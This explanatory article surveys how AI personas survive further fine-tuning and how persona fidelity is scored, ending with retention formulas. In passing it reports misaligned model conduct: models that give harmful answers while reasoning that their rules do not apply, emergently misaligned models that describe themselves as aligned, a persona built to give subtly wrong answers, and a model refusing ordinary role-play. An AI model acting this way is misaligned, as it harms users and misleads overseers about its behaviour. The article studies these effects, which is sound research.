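# Persona retention after specialised fine-tuning: measuring persona fidelity and its trade-off with new content

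## What it means for a persona to survive further training

In research on language models, a persona is a recognisable set of traits, values, knowledge and manner that a model shows consistently across prompts. Persona retention is the share of it that remains after further training on something else. Suppose a company runs a tutor built on a language model. The tutor is patient, asks students for a first attempt before explaining anything, refuses to write homework they will hand in, and often says "show me your working". The company then trains the model on a chemistry course of several thousand questions with worked answers. Afterwards the tutor balances equations it used to get wrong, and the company wants to know whether it still behaves like the same tutor.

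The answer depends on how the model came to be the tutor in the first place.

The company may have created the character with a prompted persona, a few lines of instruction placed before every conversation. The model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) then contain nothing about this particular tutor, so fine-tuning on chemistry can't erase it. But fine-tuning can damage the model's general ability to take on a role, so the question for the owner is whether the model, given the same instruction, can still play the tutor as well as it did before.

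The company may instead have trained the character into the weights, so that it appears without an instruction. Lambert (2026) calls this character training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after pretraining, and reports that it holds up better than prompting. A test of a trained-in character has to leave the instruction out and check whether the model still behaves like the tutor.

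The remaining possibility is that nobody assigned a persona. A released chat model still has a default assistant persona, usually helpful, polite and a little formal. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) takes up an older argument that this assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from its training data. The tutoring company did not write that character and probably has no full description of it, so it can only compare the model with how it was before fine-tuning and look for changes nobody intended.

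Within one product, one of these can survive further training while another changes. A prompted tutor is built on a default assistant, and the training might leave the tutor intact but change what the model does in situations the tutor's instructions don't cover. In all three cases, measuring retention means scoring persona fidelity (how closely the output matches the intended persona, on a stated instrument) before and after the further training, and stating the baseline.

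### How training puts a character in and takes it out

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is one of a handful of training methods that recur in this literature. Developers give the model questions with ready-made answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, except that developers usually leave the question out of the error calculation. The chemistry course would most likely use SFT.

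Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. In its most common simple form, direct preference optimization (DPO), each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model, which limits how far the trained model moves from that copy.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and is rewarded only for those a checker accepts, such as a correct number or code that passes its tests. The checker does not score persona traits such as patience. Lambert notes that developers may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) typically makes one or two passes.

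LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can be combined with any of these. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, and it is common because this uses fewer computing resources.

In fine-tuning on synthetic documents, another model writes articles, memos or stories that describe the character, and the target model trains on them as plain text. The target model can learn the character's behaviour this way without seeing any demonstrations of it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

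Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, combined several of these steps to give gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a new character. They wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules. They then applied SFT on answers that gpt-oss-20b had written with the constitution in its prompt, but removed the constitution from the prompt for training. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a second model judged each answer against the rules.

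The cheese preferences help show whether the character training worked, because the original gpt-oss-20b rarely picks the listed cheese and almost always does after training. The same is true of picking the American company. The original model already follows the rules on honesty and harm to some extent, so good behaviour on those is weak evidence that the training worked. Any retention study has the same difficulty. If every chat model is polite, a tutor's politeness after the chemistry course is poor evidence that the tutor persona survived.

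Catastrophic forgetting is the usual explanation when a persona does not survive further training. Many of the same weights serve both a model's patience and its knowledge of chemistry. When the model is fine-tuned only on chemistry, each gradient update makes a small change to the weights to reduce the error on the current batch of examples. If an update changes weights that the model's patience relies on, the model becomes less patient. The training curve will not show this, because nothing in the batch tests for patience.

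Lambert describes a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues in which a model navigated city streets from written directions. The researchers trained it to answer in absolute terms (north, east) and tested it on the same task in relative terms (left, right). SFT reduced the share of correct steps on the relative version from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

Lambert's explanation uses KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. KL(P‖Q) is the average of log P(x) − log Q(x) over outputs x drawn from P, so the order of P and Q determines where the outputs come from. Minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising KL(target‖model), an average over someone else's answers, which the model may almost never have produced itself. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model amounts to minimising KL(model‖target), an average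 over the model's own answers, so each update stays near what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose 2026 study Lambert also summarises, found that forgetting on old tasks tracks the KL divergence between the original and the trained model (R² = 0.96), even though they measured the divergence only on prompts from the new task. The whole difference between SFT and reinforcement learning came from whether the model itself had produced the training data.

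These experiments all concern skills. They make it plausible that a model would lose its persona under SFT on outside data, but nobody in them scored a persona before and after training.

### Other things that go by the same names

"Persona drift" most often refers to change within one conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it for a model's progressive divergence from its assigned role, and reviews the common explanation that an instruction at the top of the context has less influence as more text follows it. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested seven models in long dialogues and found that prompted personas faded towards the models' baseline behaviour, most of all in goal-oriented dialogues, even though the weights did not change. If a tutor persona is curt by the fortieth exchange but returns to normal in a fresh conversation, fine-tuning on chemistry is not the obvious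 cause.

The default assistant drifts within conversations too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activations and found the largest departures from the assistant in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, with only slight movement in coding and writing. *ContextEcho* (2026) did find drift in coding, in long sessions where the model works through a programming job step by step. The size of the effect varied widely across the 23 models it tested, which came from 10 organisations. The results need not conflict, since *ContextEcho* scored the style and self-description of the output and followed some sessions for up to 1,500 steps. To measure retention, researchers have to take the before and after scores at the same point in a conversation, or they will mix drift within the conversation with change from further training.

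*Objective Matters* (2026) uses "persona drift" for change that fine-tuning causes, measured against the model before fine-tuning. *EduPersona* (2025), a benchmark of simulated students, uses "persona retention ability" for holding a character through ten turns of an English lesson. Its fine-tuned models kept their traits after the explicit prompts were gone, which is evidence that fine-tuning had put the personas into the weights. The models had no later training on different material, so the results don't show whether the personas would survive it.

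A change of input format can affect how well a model keeps to a persona, even without further training. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as game characters who, according to the scene description, could not hear or could not understand a line of dialogue. Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. Zhang counted how often a reply contained its own scene's fact and subtracted how often it contained the twin's, to cancel out lucky guesses. In one input format, Gemma-4-31B did not reveal unheard speech, with a net score of 0. When Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, with no training in between, the score rose to 62 percentage points. A study that tests the tutor in a chat window before the course and in a worksheet template afterwards could therefore record a large loss that the course did not cause.

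Resistance to attack also needs its own measurement, because a tutor may withstand a user's attempts to argue or trick it out of its character (jailbreaks, when the aim is forbidden content) even though its persona is not intact. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 billion parameters on text with short first-person reflections on a constitution inserted. When the reflections came only near the end of pretraining, the models resisted jailbreaks at least as well as those that had seen them from the start, but followed the constitution hardly better than models trained without any. *Objective Matters* found a similar difference with inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. It made models clearly more robust to attack, but their personas drifted about as much as with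 plain SFT.

### Two hard cases

Minder and colleagues define a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes, including traits, values and style. Style can vary with the situation, as when people write formally at work and casually to friends, but values must stay consistent. By this definition, a tutor model has lost its persona if, after fine-tuning on chemistry, it still says "show me your working" but now writes the student's homework.

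Further training can change a model's manner and values separately. Lambert describes versions of a Llama model that researchers had fine-tuned to be sarcastic, caring, casual or poetic. All of them declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own voice. Khursheed and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they rewarded their character-trained models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. By the end of this training, 92% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not cover the case, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The figure was 34% for gpt-oss-20b without character training. The character-trained models still talked about their rules while breaking them, so measuring retention by counting mentions of the rules would have given an excellent score.

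Values do not always decide whether a persona has survived. If a character's specification says only that it talks like a pirate, its speech is most of what there is to retain. It is sensible to score each part that the specification names and report the scores separately. If the specification includes values, as the tutor's does, a high score on manner cannot make up for losing them. *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating conversations between personas, checks for this loss by asking about motives and goals at intervals, on the grounds that wording can stay the same while motives become more generic.

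The other hard case is a character that knows too much. For example, the tutor might be an apothecary of 1800, while the chemistry course includes the periodic table, which did not exist then. After training, the model has these facts in its weights, and there is no practical way to block its access to them. It is hard to say whether the apothecary has survived.

A persona such as an apothecary can survive training that teaches the model facts the character would not know, provided the character does not use them. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark of characters from several cultures, rightly focuses on the limit of the character's knowledge and treats recognising that limit as a different ability from keeping to it. In Zhang's experiments, characters played by 11 open-weight models used speech they could not understand at a net rate of 67 percentage points, and speech they could not hear at 72.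 Yet when asked out of character, ten of the 11 models correctly reported in at least 87% of the scenes that the character could not understand the speech. Counting only the scenes where the model had got this right barely changed the rate, from 67 points to 68. Five of six proprietary models rarely let characters use speech they could not have understood or heard, so the task is possible.

Zhang put the hidden facts in the prompt, whereas a course puts them in the weights, so the result bears only indirectly on the apothecary. These models also leaked without any specialised training, so an owner with no score from before the course would blame the chemistry training for a fault the model already had.

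### The persona selection model

Forgetting might erase a character, but Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, offer an account in which a character can disappear without anything being erased. They claim only to have named the idea and collected the evidence, not to have originated it. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some grasp of who is speaking. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training on an answer y to a prompt x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

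The best-known support is emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned only to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. This makes more sense if slipping vulnerabilities into someone's program is evidence of a malicious programmer than if training only teaches a coding habit. When researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for it, the broad misalignment did not appear. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls this misalignment is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the fine-tuning brought forward a character the model already had.

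For the tutor, this account leads to different predictions from simple forgetting. The style of the training answers should matter more than the amount of chemistry in them. Worked answers in the tutor's own manner would strengthen the persona, while the same facts in the flat prose of an answer key would pull the model towards the kind of person who writes answer keys. If every training answer gives the full solution at once, the model may learn that the tutor hands over solutions, and its refusal to write homework could weaken even though no example mentioned homework. A lost tutor should also be fairly easy to recover, because the model could still produce the character and a one-line instruction might be enough to bring it back. If the tutor was lost through forgetting, with the weights behind it overwritten, the same instruction would produce a poorer imitation.

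Results from Minder and colleagues give some indirect support to the idea that later training has to pick out a persona installed in pretraining. The benefits of the persona they installed shrank when the later dialogue training did not match it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) extends the idea by proposing that how far a learned behaviour spreads depends on which persona the training context evokes, relative to the default one.

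Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how strongly a trained behaviour shows up inside the training domain with how strongly it shows up elsewhere. Across model families the two rose together along much the same line, and changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model up or down that line. This is what one would expect if more training simply gave a model more evidence for a character. But when they fine-tuned only the later layers, the models learned the unsafe behaviour strongly in its own domain and showed it less elsewhere. The examples were evidence for the same character either way, so something besides the evidence must affect how far a behaviour spreads.

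Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. They think the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only updates the model's guess about who is speaking, is too strong, and they point to internal features that appear only after post-training (under 1% of features in one study). Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter write-up for general readers, raises the worry that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less persona-like. Post-training grew a good deal during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that the account did not become a worse guide over that year, but they did not measure this.

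## How persona fidelity is scored

To find out whether the tutor model kept its persona after fine-tuning on chemistry, its owner has to score transcripts from before and after the training. Researchers have several scoring methods, but they built most of them to rank models as role-players or to show that character training had worked, and hardly any with later training in mind. A retention score should fall when the model loses the persona and hold steady when only the subject matter changes, and it isn't obvious that the popular methods do either.

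### Marks from a second model

Most often a second language model does the marking. It reads a description of the persona, a question and the answer, and grades the answer against a written rubric. Samuel, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *PersonaGym*, built a version for prompted personas that later studies have reused. GPT-4o reads a persona, such as a 26-year-old aspiring writer from Mexico City who works as a barista, and picks settings that suit her from a list of 150. It then writes ten questions for each of five tasks:

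- Expected Action puts the persona in a situation, and the judge marks whether it does what such a person would do.
- Action Justification has the persona explain something it has supposedly done.
- Linguistic Habits covers jargon, tone and turns of phrase.
- Persona Consistency consists of direct questions about the facts in the description.
- Toxicity Control tries to provoke an offensive answer, and restraint earns the higher marks.

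Each answer is scored from 1 to 5. On the Expected Action task, a 1 means the actions are completely out of keeping with the persona, and a 5 means the best action this person could reasonably have taken. For every question, a model also writes a sample answer for each score, so the judges can look for the closest match. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B both grade every answer, and the PersonaScore is the average over judges and tasks.

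Samuel and colleagues tested ten models, all now old, on 200 personas. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for the highest PersonaScore, 4.51. Llama-3-8B, a small model, scored 4.49, the same as GPT-4.1. Nine of the ten models scored between 3.98 and 4.51, a range so narrow that changes would be hard to detect in a retention study. If the chemistry course lowered the tutor's Linguistic Habits score by a full point and left the other task scores unchanged, its PersonaScore would drop by only 0.2.

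The average also includes Toxicity Control, a task that a model can pass with no persona at all. Claude 3 Haiku refused role-play questions 8.5 times as often as the model with the next-highest refusal rate, often on the grounds that it was an AI assistant without personal experience. It still scored 4.94 on Toxicity Control, and without that task its overall score would be about 3.3 instead of 3.64. A tutor that had reverted to the default assistant would presumably do just as well on that task, so the five task scores are more informative than their average.

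*Beyond Recall* (2026) objects more broadly that the benchmark scores how a persona presents itself, and that a model can keep up a voice without predicting the person's decisions. This is slightly overstated, because the Expected Action task does test decisions. But the aspiring writer from Mexico City is fictional, so there is no record of what she did in the library, and the judge can only score whether an action is plausible. The tutor is easier to score because its specification settles some decisions in advance. A rubric item such as "does not write out homework the student will hand in" has a right answer regardless of the reply's voice.

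### Asking the model about itself

Questionnaires are cheaper, and can do without a judge. The model gets a question with fixed answers, for instance whether it would rather (A) give a stuck student the solution or (B) ask what the student has tried. The crudest score is the share of answers that fit the trait. A finer one uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token before it writes anything. Suppose the model puts 0.60 on B and 0.20 on A, with the rest on other tokens. The probability of the trait-consistent answer, out of the two on offer, is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. If the chemistry course moves the figures to 0.45 and 0.35, the score falls to 0.56. The model's likeliest answer is still B, so a simple count of answers would miss the change entirely. (Researchers have to ask each question with the letters swapped as well, since a model may just favour one letter.)

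Questionnaires also work for prompted personas, with the model answering in character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared such answers from models before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. After fine-tuning, the models chose extreme ratings more often, and their ratings varied more when the same question was repeated in the same role. An average would hide much of this, because a mean of 3 on a five-point scale can come from steady 3s or from a mixture of 1s and 5s. So evaluators need to ask each question several times and report the spread of its ratings.

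An assistant's answers about its own character are plausibly evidence of how it behaves. On the persona selection model, the assistant answers these questions in character, as it does any others. An assistant that training has made malicious could therefore report malice without introspection, by answering as a malicious assistant would. Self-report would then track behaviour because both come from the same persona.

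Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this and found it holds for some models and fails badly for others. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct separately on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions, ten times each. A judge rated how harmful the answers were. They then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled.

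When describing themselves, the models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice picked the misaligned system in 96–100% of runs. This was a fair description, since their worst answer out of ten was harmful on 87–93% of the questions. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always picked the aligned system, although their worst answer out of ten was harmful on 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively.

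Another test makes it less likely that the second group was only reacting to the wording of the two descriptions. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own earlier answers next to an opposite answer and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The risky-finance model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same difference between datasets, but it was smaller.

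Self-ratings on a scale can detect a change that a forced choice misses. When the models rated themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the ones that had called themselves aligned in the forced choice scored 0.28–0.41, against 0.04 for the original model. Comparing ratings before and after fine-tuning would have revealed a problem, but not its severity. Self-ratings can also change when behaviour doesn't. Training a model to claim consciousness before giving it the harmful data raised its self-rated misalignment compared with the harmful data alone, but hardly changed the share of harmful answers. Preliminary measurements of internal activations also suggest that self-assessment and harmful behaviour can vary separately, since the directions that encode them were nearly at right angles in every model.

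All of this evidence comes from deliberately harmful training. A chemistry course might create a smaller gap between how a model describes itself and how it behaves, but there is no reason to assume so. Self-report is best treated as a score for self-description, which is a real part of a persona. A tutor that says it always asks for a first attempt may still hand over the solution, and only a transcript of its teaching will show this.

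### What the model picks when it has a choice

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, wanted a measure that avoids self-report, because earlier studies had found only a weak correlation between how models describe their personality and how people perceive it. They first trained characters to measure, including the sarcastic, caring and poetic Llama models that wouldn't say where to buy steroids.

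The 11 personas are sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic, loving, "flourishing" (candid, and concerned above all with the good of humanity) and misaligned. Each has a constitution of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, includes a willingness to tease people gently. Each persona was trained in two stages into three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B).

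In the distillation stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.

In the introspection stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character in response to ten prompts, one of which asked for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself in the same persona. Maiya and colleagues then ran supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 texts. This stage is meant to have the model fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and that it had eight guiding principles.

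To measure the effect, the researchers ran contests between traits drawn from a list of about 150 single words, such as *pedantic* and *supportive*. In each contest, they told the model to adopt one of two randomly drawn traits without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had chosen. They ran 25,000 contests, so each trait appeared in about 330, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

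If traits A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A's new rating is R_A + K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E_A is the expected result, and K limits how much one result can change a rating. In an invented example, *supportive* is rated 1,100, *pedantic* is rated 900, and K = 32. The expected result for *pedantic* is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If the model answers pedantically, *pedantic* gains 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points and rises to 924.3, while *supportive* falls to 1,075.7. If the model answers supportively, which is the more likely result, *supportive* gains only 7.7 points and *pedantic* loses the same amount.

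Before training, the three models favoured different traits. Qwen leaned towards *methodical* and *formal* and Llama towards *colloquial*, while Gemma's highest-rated trait was *anxious* when it was told to choose whichever it would most like. The rank correlation between the models' trait orderings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so the three models ended up with much the same character. The ratings also spread out, so the models were choosing more decisively. The contests also showed differences between similar personas. The loving and flourishing personas both moved away from traits like arrogance, but the flourishing persona put more weight on ethics and less on flattery.

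Maiya and colleagues emphasise that training suppressed traits opposite to the desired ones, even though the constitutions never mention those opposites. Some traits had to fall, because in an Elo system one trait gains points only when another loses them, but it is informative that the natural opposites were the ones that fell. Because the scoring is zero-sum, the ratings also can't show whether a model has become weaker at expressing traits in general, except perhaps through a narrower spread.

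Trait contests are especially useful for measuring retention because they don't need a description of the persona. The tutoring company never wrote down its model's default assistant persona, but it could run the contests before and after the chemistry course and see which of 150 traits had changed. However, the model has to follow an unusual instruction to choose a trait without revealing which one. If fine-tuning makes the model worse at following it, the contests will partly measure that decline rather than a change in persona.

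### Guessing the persona from the text

Maiya and colleagues used a classifier to test whether the trained characters were more than role-play. They trained ModernBERT, a small text-classification model, to identify which of the 11 personas had produced a response. They then told the character-trained models, in eight different wordings, to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and checked whether the classifier could still identify the persona.

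Characters set by a system prompt broke easily under this, and the models went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations while it writes, held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuned characters held up best on average, and better with the introspection stage than without.

A related test bears more directly on retention. The original model, before character training, wrote the first reply in a conversation. The character-trained model was then given that reply as if it were its own and asked to say more. It could continue as the bland assistant or return to character. The classifier's performance is given as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how often the persona it names is correct with how many examples of each persona it finds. After distillation alone, F1 was 0.79 for Llama,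 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. After the full pipeline, it was 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. So the introspective texts made the characters less easily swayed by earlier text in the conversation. However, the test involved no further training, and a character that recovers from one bland reply may not survive fine-tuning on several thousand worked chemistry answers.

A classifier is fast and gives the same text the same label every time. But it learns whatever separates its training examples, and a poetic assistant is much easier to identify by its rhyme than by its values. This classifier also had to choose among 11 personas, with no option for an ordinary assistant, so it assigned a persona even to responses that no longer showed one. For the tutor, a classifier trained on lessons from before the course would have no examples of it discussing reaction rates, and may label the tutor as a different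 speaker because of the new vocabulary. The training data would need to include examples of the tutor on chemistry, perhaps generated by the old model with the course material in its prompt.

Maiya and colleagues also had GLM 4.5 Air compare pairs of responses for coherence, and kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order. The full pipeline beat prompting in 89.2% of comparisons for Llama and 93.4% for Qwen, but 56.5% for Gemma. It beat steering in 78.4%, 94.4% and 82.1% of comparisons for the three models respectively, and distillation alone in 77.0%, 75.4% and 87.9%. GLM was also the teacher in the first stage and the judge in the trait contests, so it graded models on traits, such as sarcasm, that they had learned from it. The researchers acknowledge the risk of circularity and call for human raters and other judges.

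Finally, they checked whether the character training had made the models less capable. They ran three of the personas on five standard multiple-choice benchmarks and concluded that only the misaligned one noticeably lowered scores. With that persona, Llama fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 59.2% to 41.9% on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The drops may be the persona working as intended, since its constitution encourages subtly wrong answers.

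The scores for the benign personas changed somewhat more than that conclusion implies. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one, with standard errors of about 1.2 points. The same two models gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. Gemma gained five or six points on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation. No other score for these two personas moved by more than three and a half points, though Llama with the flourishing persona lost about three on each of TruthfulQA, MMLU and ARC. "Little to no effect" is about right as an average, but the owner of a tutor would want to know about the seven-point drop on TruthfulQA.

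### Matching a real speaker

If the persona is a real person, the model's output can be compared with that person's own words. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, used recordings of public meetings, including those of an appeals court in Washington, a school board in Virginia and a district council in New Zealand. They fine-tuned three large models to speak as the participants and compared them with the same models when only prompted to do so.

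Two classifier scores measure persona fidelity. For the fool rate, a separate yes-or-no classifier for each speaker predicts whether a generated line could be theirs. For attribution accuracy, a single classifier identifies which of the speakers a line comes from. Lines that any board member might say can score well on the first and badly on the second. Without extra annotation of the transcripts, fine-tuning raised the fool rate from 0.26 to 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B, from 0.38 to 0.58 for Llama and from 0.33 to 0.56 for Qwen. Attribution accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.23, from 0.20 to 0.28 and from 0.15 to 0.31, respectively, so even after fine-tuning the classifier attributed more than two thirds of the lines to the wrong speaker.

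When crowdworkers were shown a four-turn excerpt from one of the same simulations and a real excerpt of the same length, they identified the real one only 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A simulation can evidently seem realistic without being faithful to a particular person, so asking people whether the tutor "sounds natural" after its course would reveal little about whether it has kept its persona.

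Merrill and Srivastava also measured perplexity on real lines that the models hadn't trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A value of 8 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower values mean a better fit to how the person talks, but perplexity can also fall for reasons unrelated to the person. When the researchers labelled each turn with its function, such as proposing a motion, the perplexity of the fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B fell from 13.52 to 8.23, while its attribution accuracy went from 0.23 to 0.20.

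Attribution only works for people whose speech is distinctive. Merrill and Srivastava left speakers out of the main results if the classifier couldn't identify their real speech with an F1 of at least 0.50. This is sensible, so the scores describe the more recognisable participants. A default assistant persona is bland almost by design and might not pass such a filter.

### Checking every line

The instruments described so far mostly grade replies one at a time. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines whole conversations in which models play a patient, a student or a chat partner. The simulated patients tended to recover from depression after a single kind remark. The paper calculates three scores from the verdicts of a judge model, which gives J = 1 for consistent and J = 0 for inconsistent.

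Prompt-to-line consistency compares each reply r_t with the persona prompt P and averages the verdicts over all T replies: (1/T) Σ J(P, r_t). Line-to-line consistency compares each reply with every earlier one and keeps the lowest verdict, so a single contradiction fails the reply: (1/(T−1)) Σ min J(r_i, r_t), with i running over earlier replies. If a tutor gives five replies and the only contradiction is between the fourth and the second, it scores 3/4. For Q&A consistency, the researchers prepare diagnostic questions about the persona, answer them once from the prompt and again from the conversation so far, and count how often the answers agree. This can catch a patient who is supposed to avoid crowds but says they are looking forward to a festival.

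Line-to-line and prompt-to-line consistency scores can differ widely. In open-ended conversation, Llama-8B scored 0.992 for line-to-line and 0.619 for prompt-to-line. Gemma-2-2B, playing a student, scored 0.928 and 0.511. A model that plays the wrong character throughout doesn't contradict itself, so a tutor that only gave answers could get a perfect line-to-line score. Prompt-to-line is therefore the score to use for retention. For a trained-in character, the judge would need the character specification, but the model would have to respond without it in the prompt.

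Abdulhai and colleagues also used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward in reinforcement learning, and it rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. They measured these gains with the same score they had trained on, from the same kind of judge, and had people rate ten dialogues as a separate check. The models were trained towards a persona and did not have to learn anything else afterwards. They also note that the score is based on a fixed persona and may penalise reasonable change. A simulated patient who improves slowly over sixty turns of good counselling is arguably a better simulation than one who never improves.

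### How far to trust the judge

Most of these scores depend at some point on a model's judgement, and the worry is that the judge rewards superficial resemblance to a persona. Samuel and colleagues give an example in which models had to play a 22-year-old writer from London describing a favourite painting to a friend. Two models gave generic praise of colour and brushstrokes, and the judges gave each of them 4.5 for Linguistic Habits, while human raters gave them 2.0. A third answer, which at least called the friend "mate", got 4.0 from the judges and 3.0 from the humans. The judges were too generous and ranked the answers in the opposite order to the humans.

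Surface signals can sway people too. A speech in the voice of an Australian environmental lawyer opened with "G'day, Your Honor", which few Australian lawyers would probably say in court. Both the judges and the humans gave it 4.5, higher than two more conventional speeches.

These are single cases. Measuring the bias properly would require varying the style of an answer while keeping its decisions the same, and none of the studies above did this. They instead report agreement with human raters, which is respectable overall but uneven. Across 1,500 answers, the rank correlation between PersonaScore and human marks averaged 0.75 over three models. For individual tasks it ranged from 0.40, for Persona Consistency in Llama-2-70B, to 0.85.

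Abdulhai and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people about 80% of the time, while people agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Raw agreement can be high by chance when raters call most lines consistent. For example, two raters who each call 95% of lines consistent, at random, will agree on about 90% of them. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper's tables give an average kappa of 0.552 between judge and humans and 0.303 among the humans, while its text gives 0.400 and 0.063. Kappa is higher between judge and humans in both sets of figures, and Abdulhai and colleagues take this as support for automatic scoring.

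Agreement with human raters supports using the judge only up to a point. If people barely agree among themselves on whether a line fits a persona, then agreeing with them is a low bar. The judge was also much weaker on some measures than others. For Q&A consistency in casual conversation, it matched human verdicts 49.6% of the time, about chance level. The five annotators in *PersonaGym* reached a kappa of 0.71 among themselves, perhaps because they used the same detailed rubric as the judges. Such a rubric helps people agree, but it may also lead them to focus on the same surface features.

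Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. *PersonaArena* (2026), a benchmark in which the tested model plays the lead in a simulated scene, uses three judges and adds a fourth model when they disagree too much. Samuel and colleagues swapped judges on a sample of 25 personas and found no significant differences. Neither approach guards against a preference that all the judges share.

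A retention study needs the same judge and rubric before and after fine-tuning. *PsyAgent* (2026) reran the PersonaGym questions with Llama-3.3-70B as the only judge, once with the rubric items in the usual order and once reversed, and states that this isn't an exact reproduction. A tutor's score from the original PersonaGym set-up therefore can't serve as the baseline for a score from the rerun, or the reverse. If the same judge always scores half a point too high, the error cancels out of the difference. A bias towards certain styles does not cancel, because training on an answer key also changes the tutor's style. The judge might then mark down a tutor that has only become terse, or fail to mark down one that still says "show me your working" but has started writing the homework. The owner can check for this by having people grade a sample of transcripts from before and after training,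 without knowing which is which.

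## How a fidelity score becomes a retention figure

Suppose the same judge, using the same rubric, scores the tutor 80 out of 100 before the chemistry course and 50 after it. The ratio of these scores, 63%, is an unreliable measure of how much of its persona the tutor kept. A model that had never been a tutor would still score above 0, since any released chat model is fairly patient and polite. The course may also have changed how tutor-like a model sounds, whether or not the model was a tutor before.

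### Four scores and three fractions

To separate these effects, the owner needs four scores on the same instrument:

- F0, the score before anyone installs the persona
- F1, the score once the persona is in place
- F2, the score after the further training
- C2, the score of a control model that had the same further training but never the persona

In an invented example, F0 = 20, F1 = 80, F2 = 50 and C2 = 35. There are then three ways to calculate retention:

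| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw retention | F2 / F1 | 50 / 80 = 0.63 |
| Baseline-corrected retention | (F2 − F0) / (F1 − F0) | 30 / 60 = 0.50 |
| Controlled retention | (F2 − C2) / (F1 − F0) | 15 / 60 = 0.25 |

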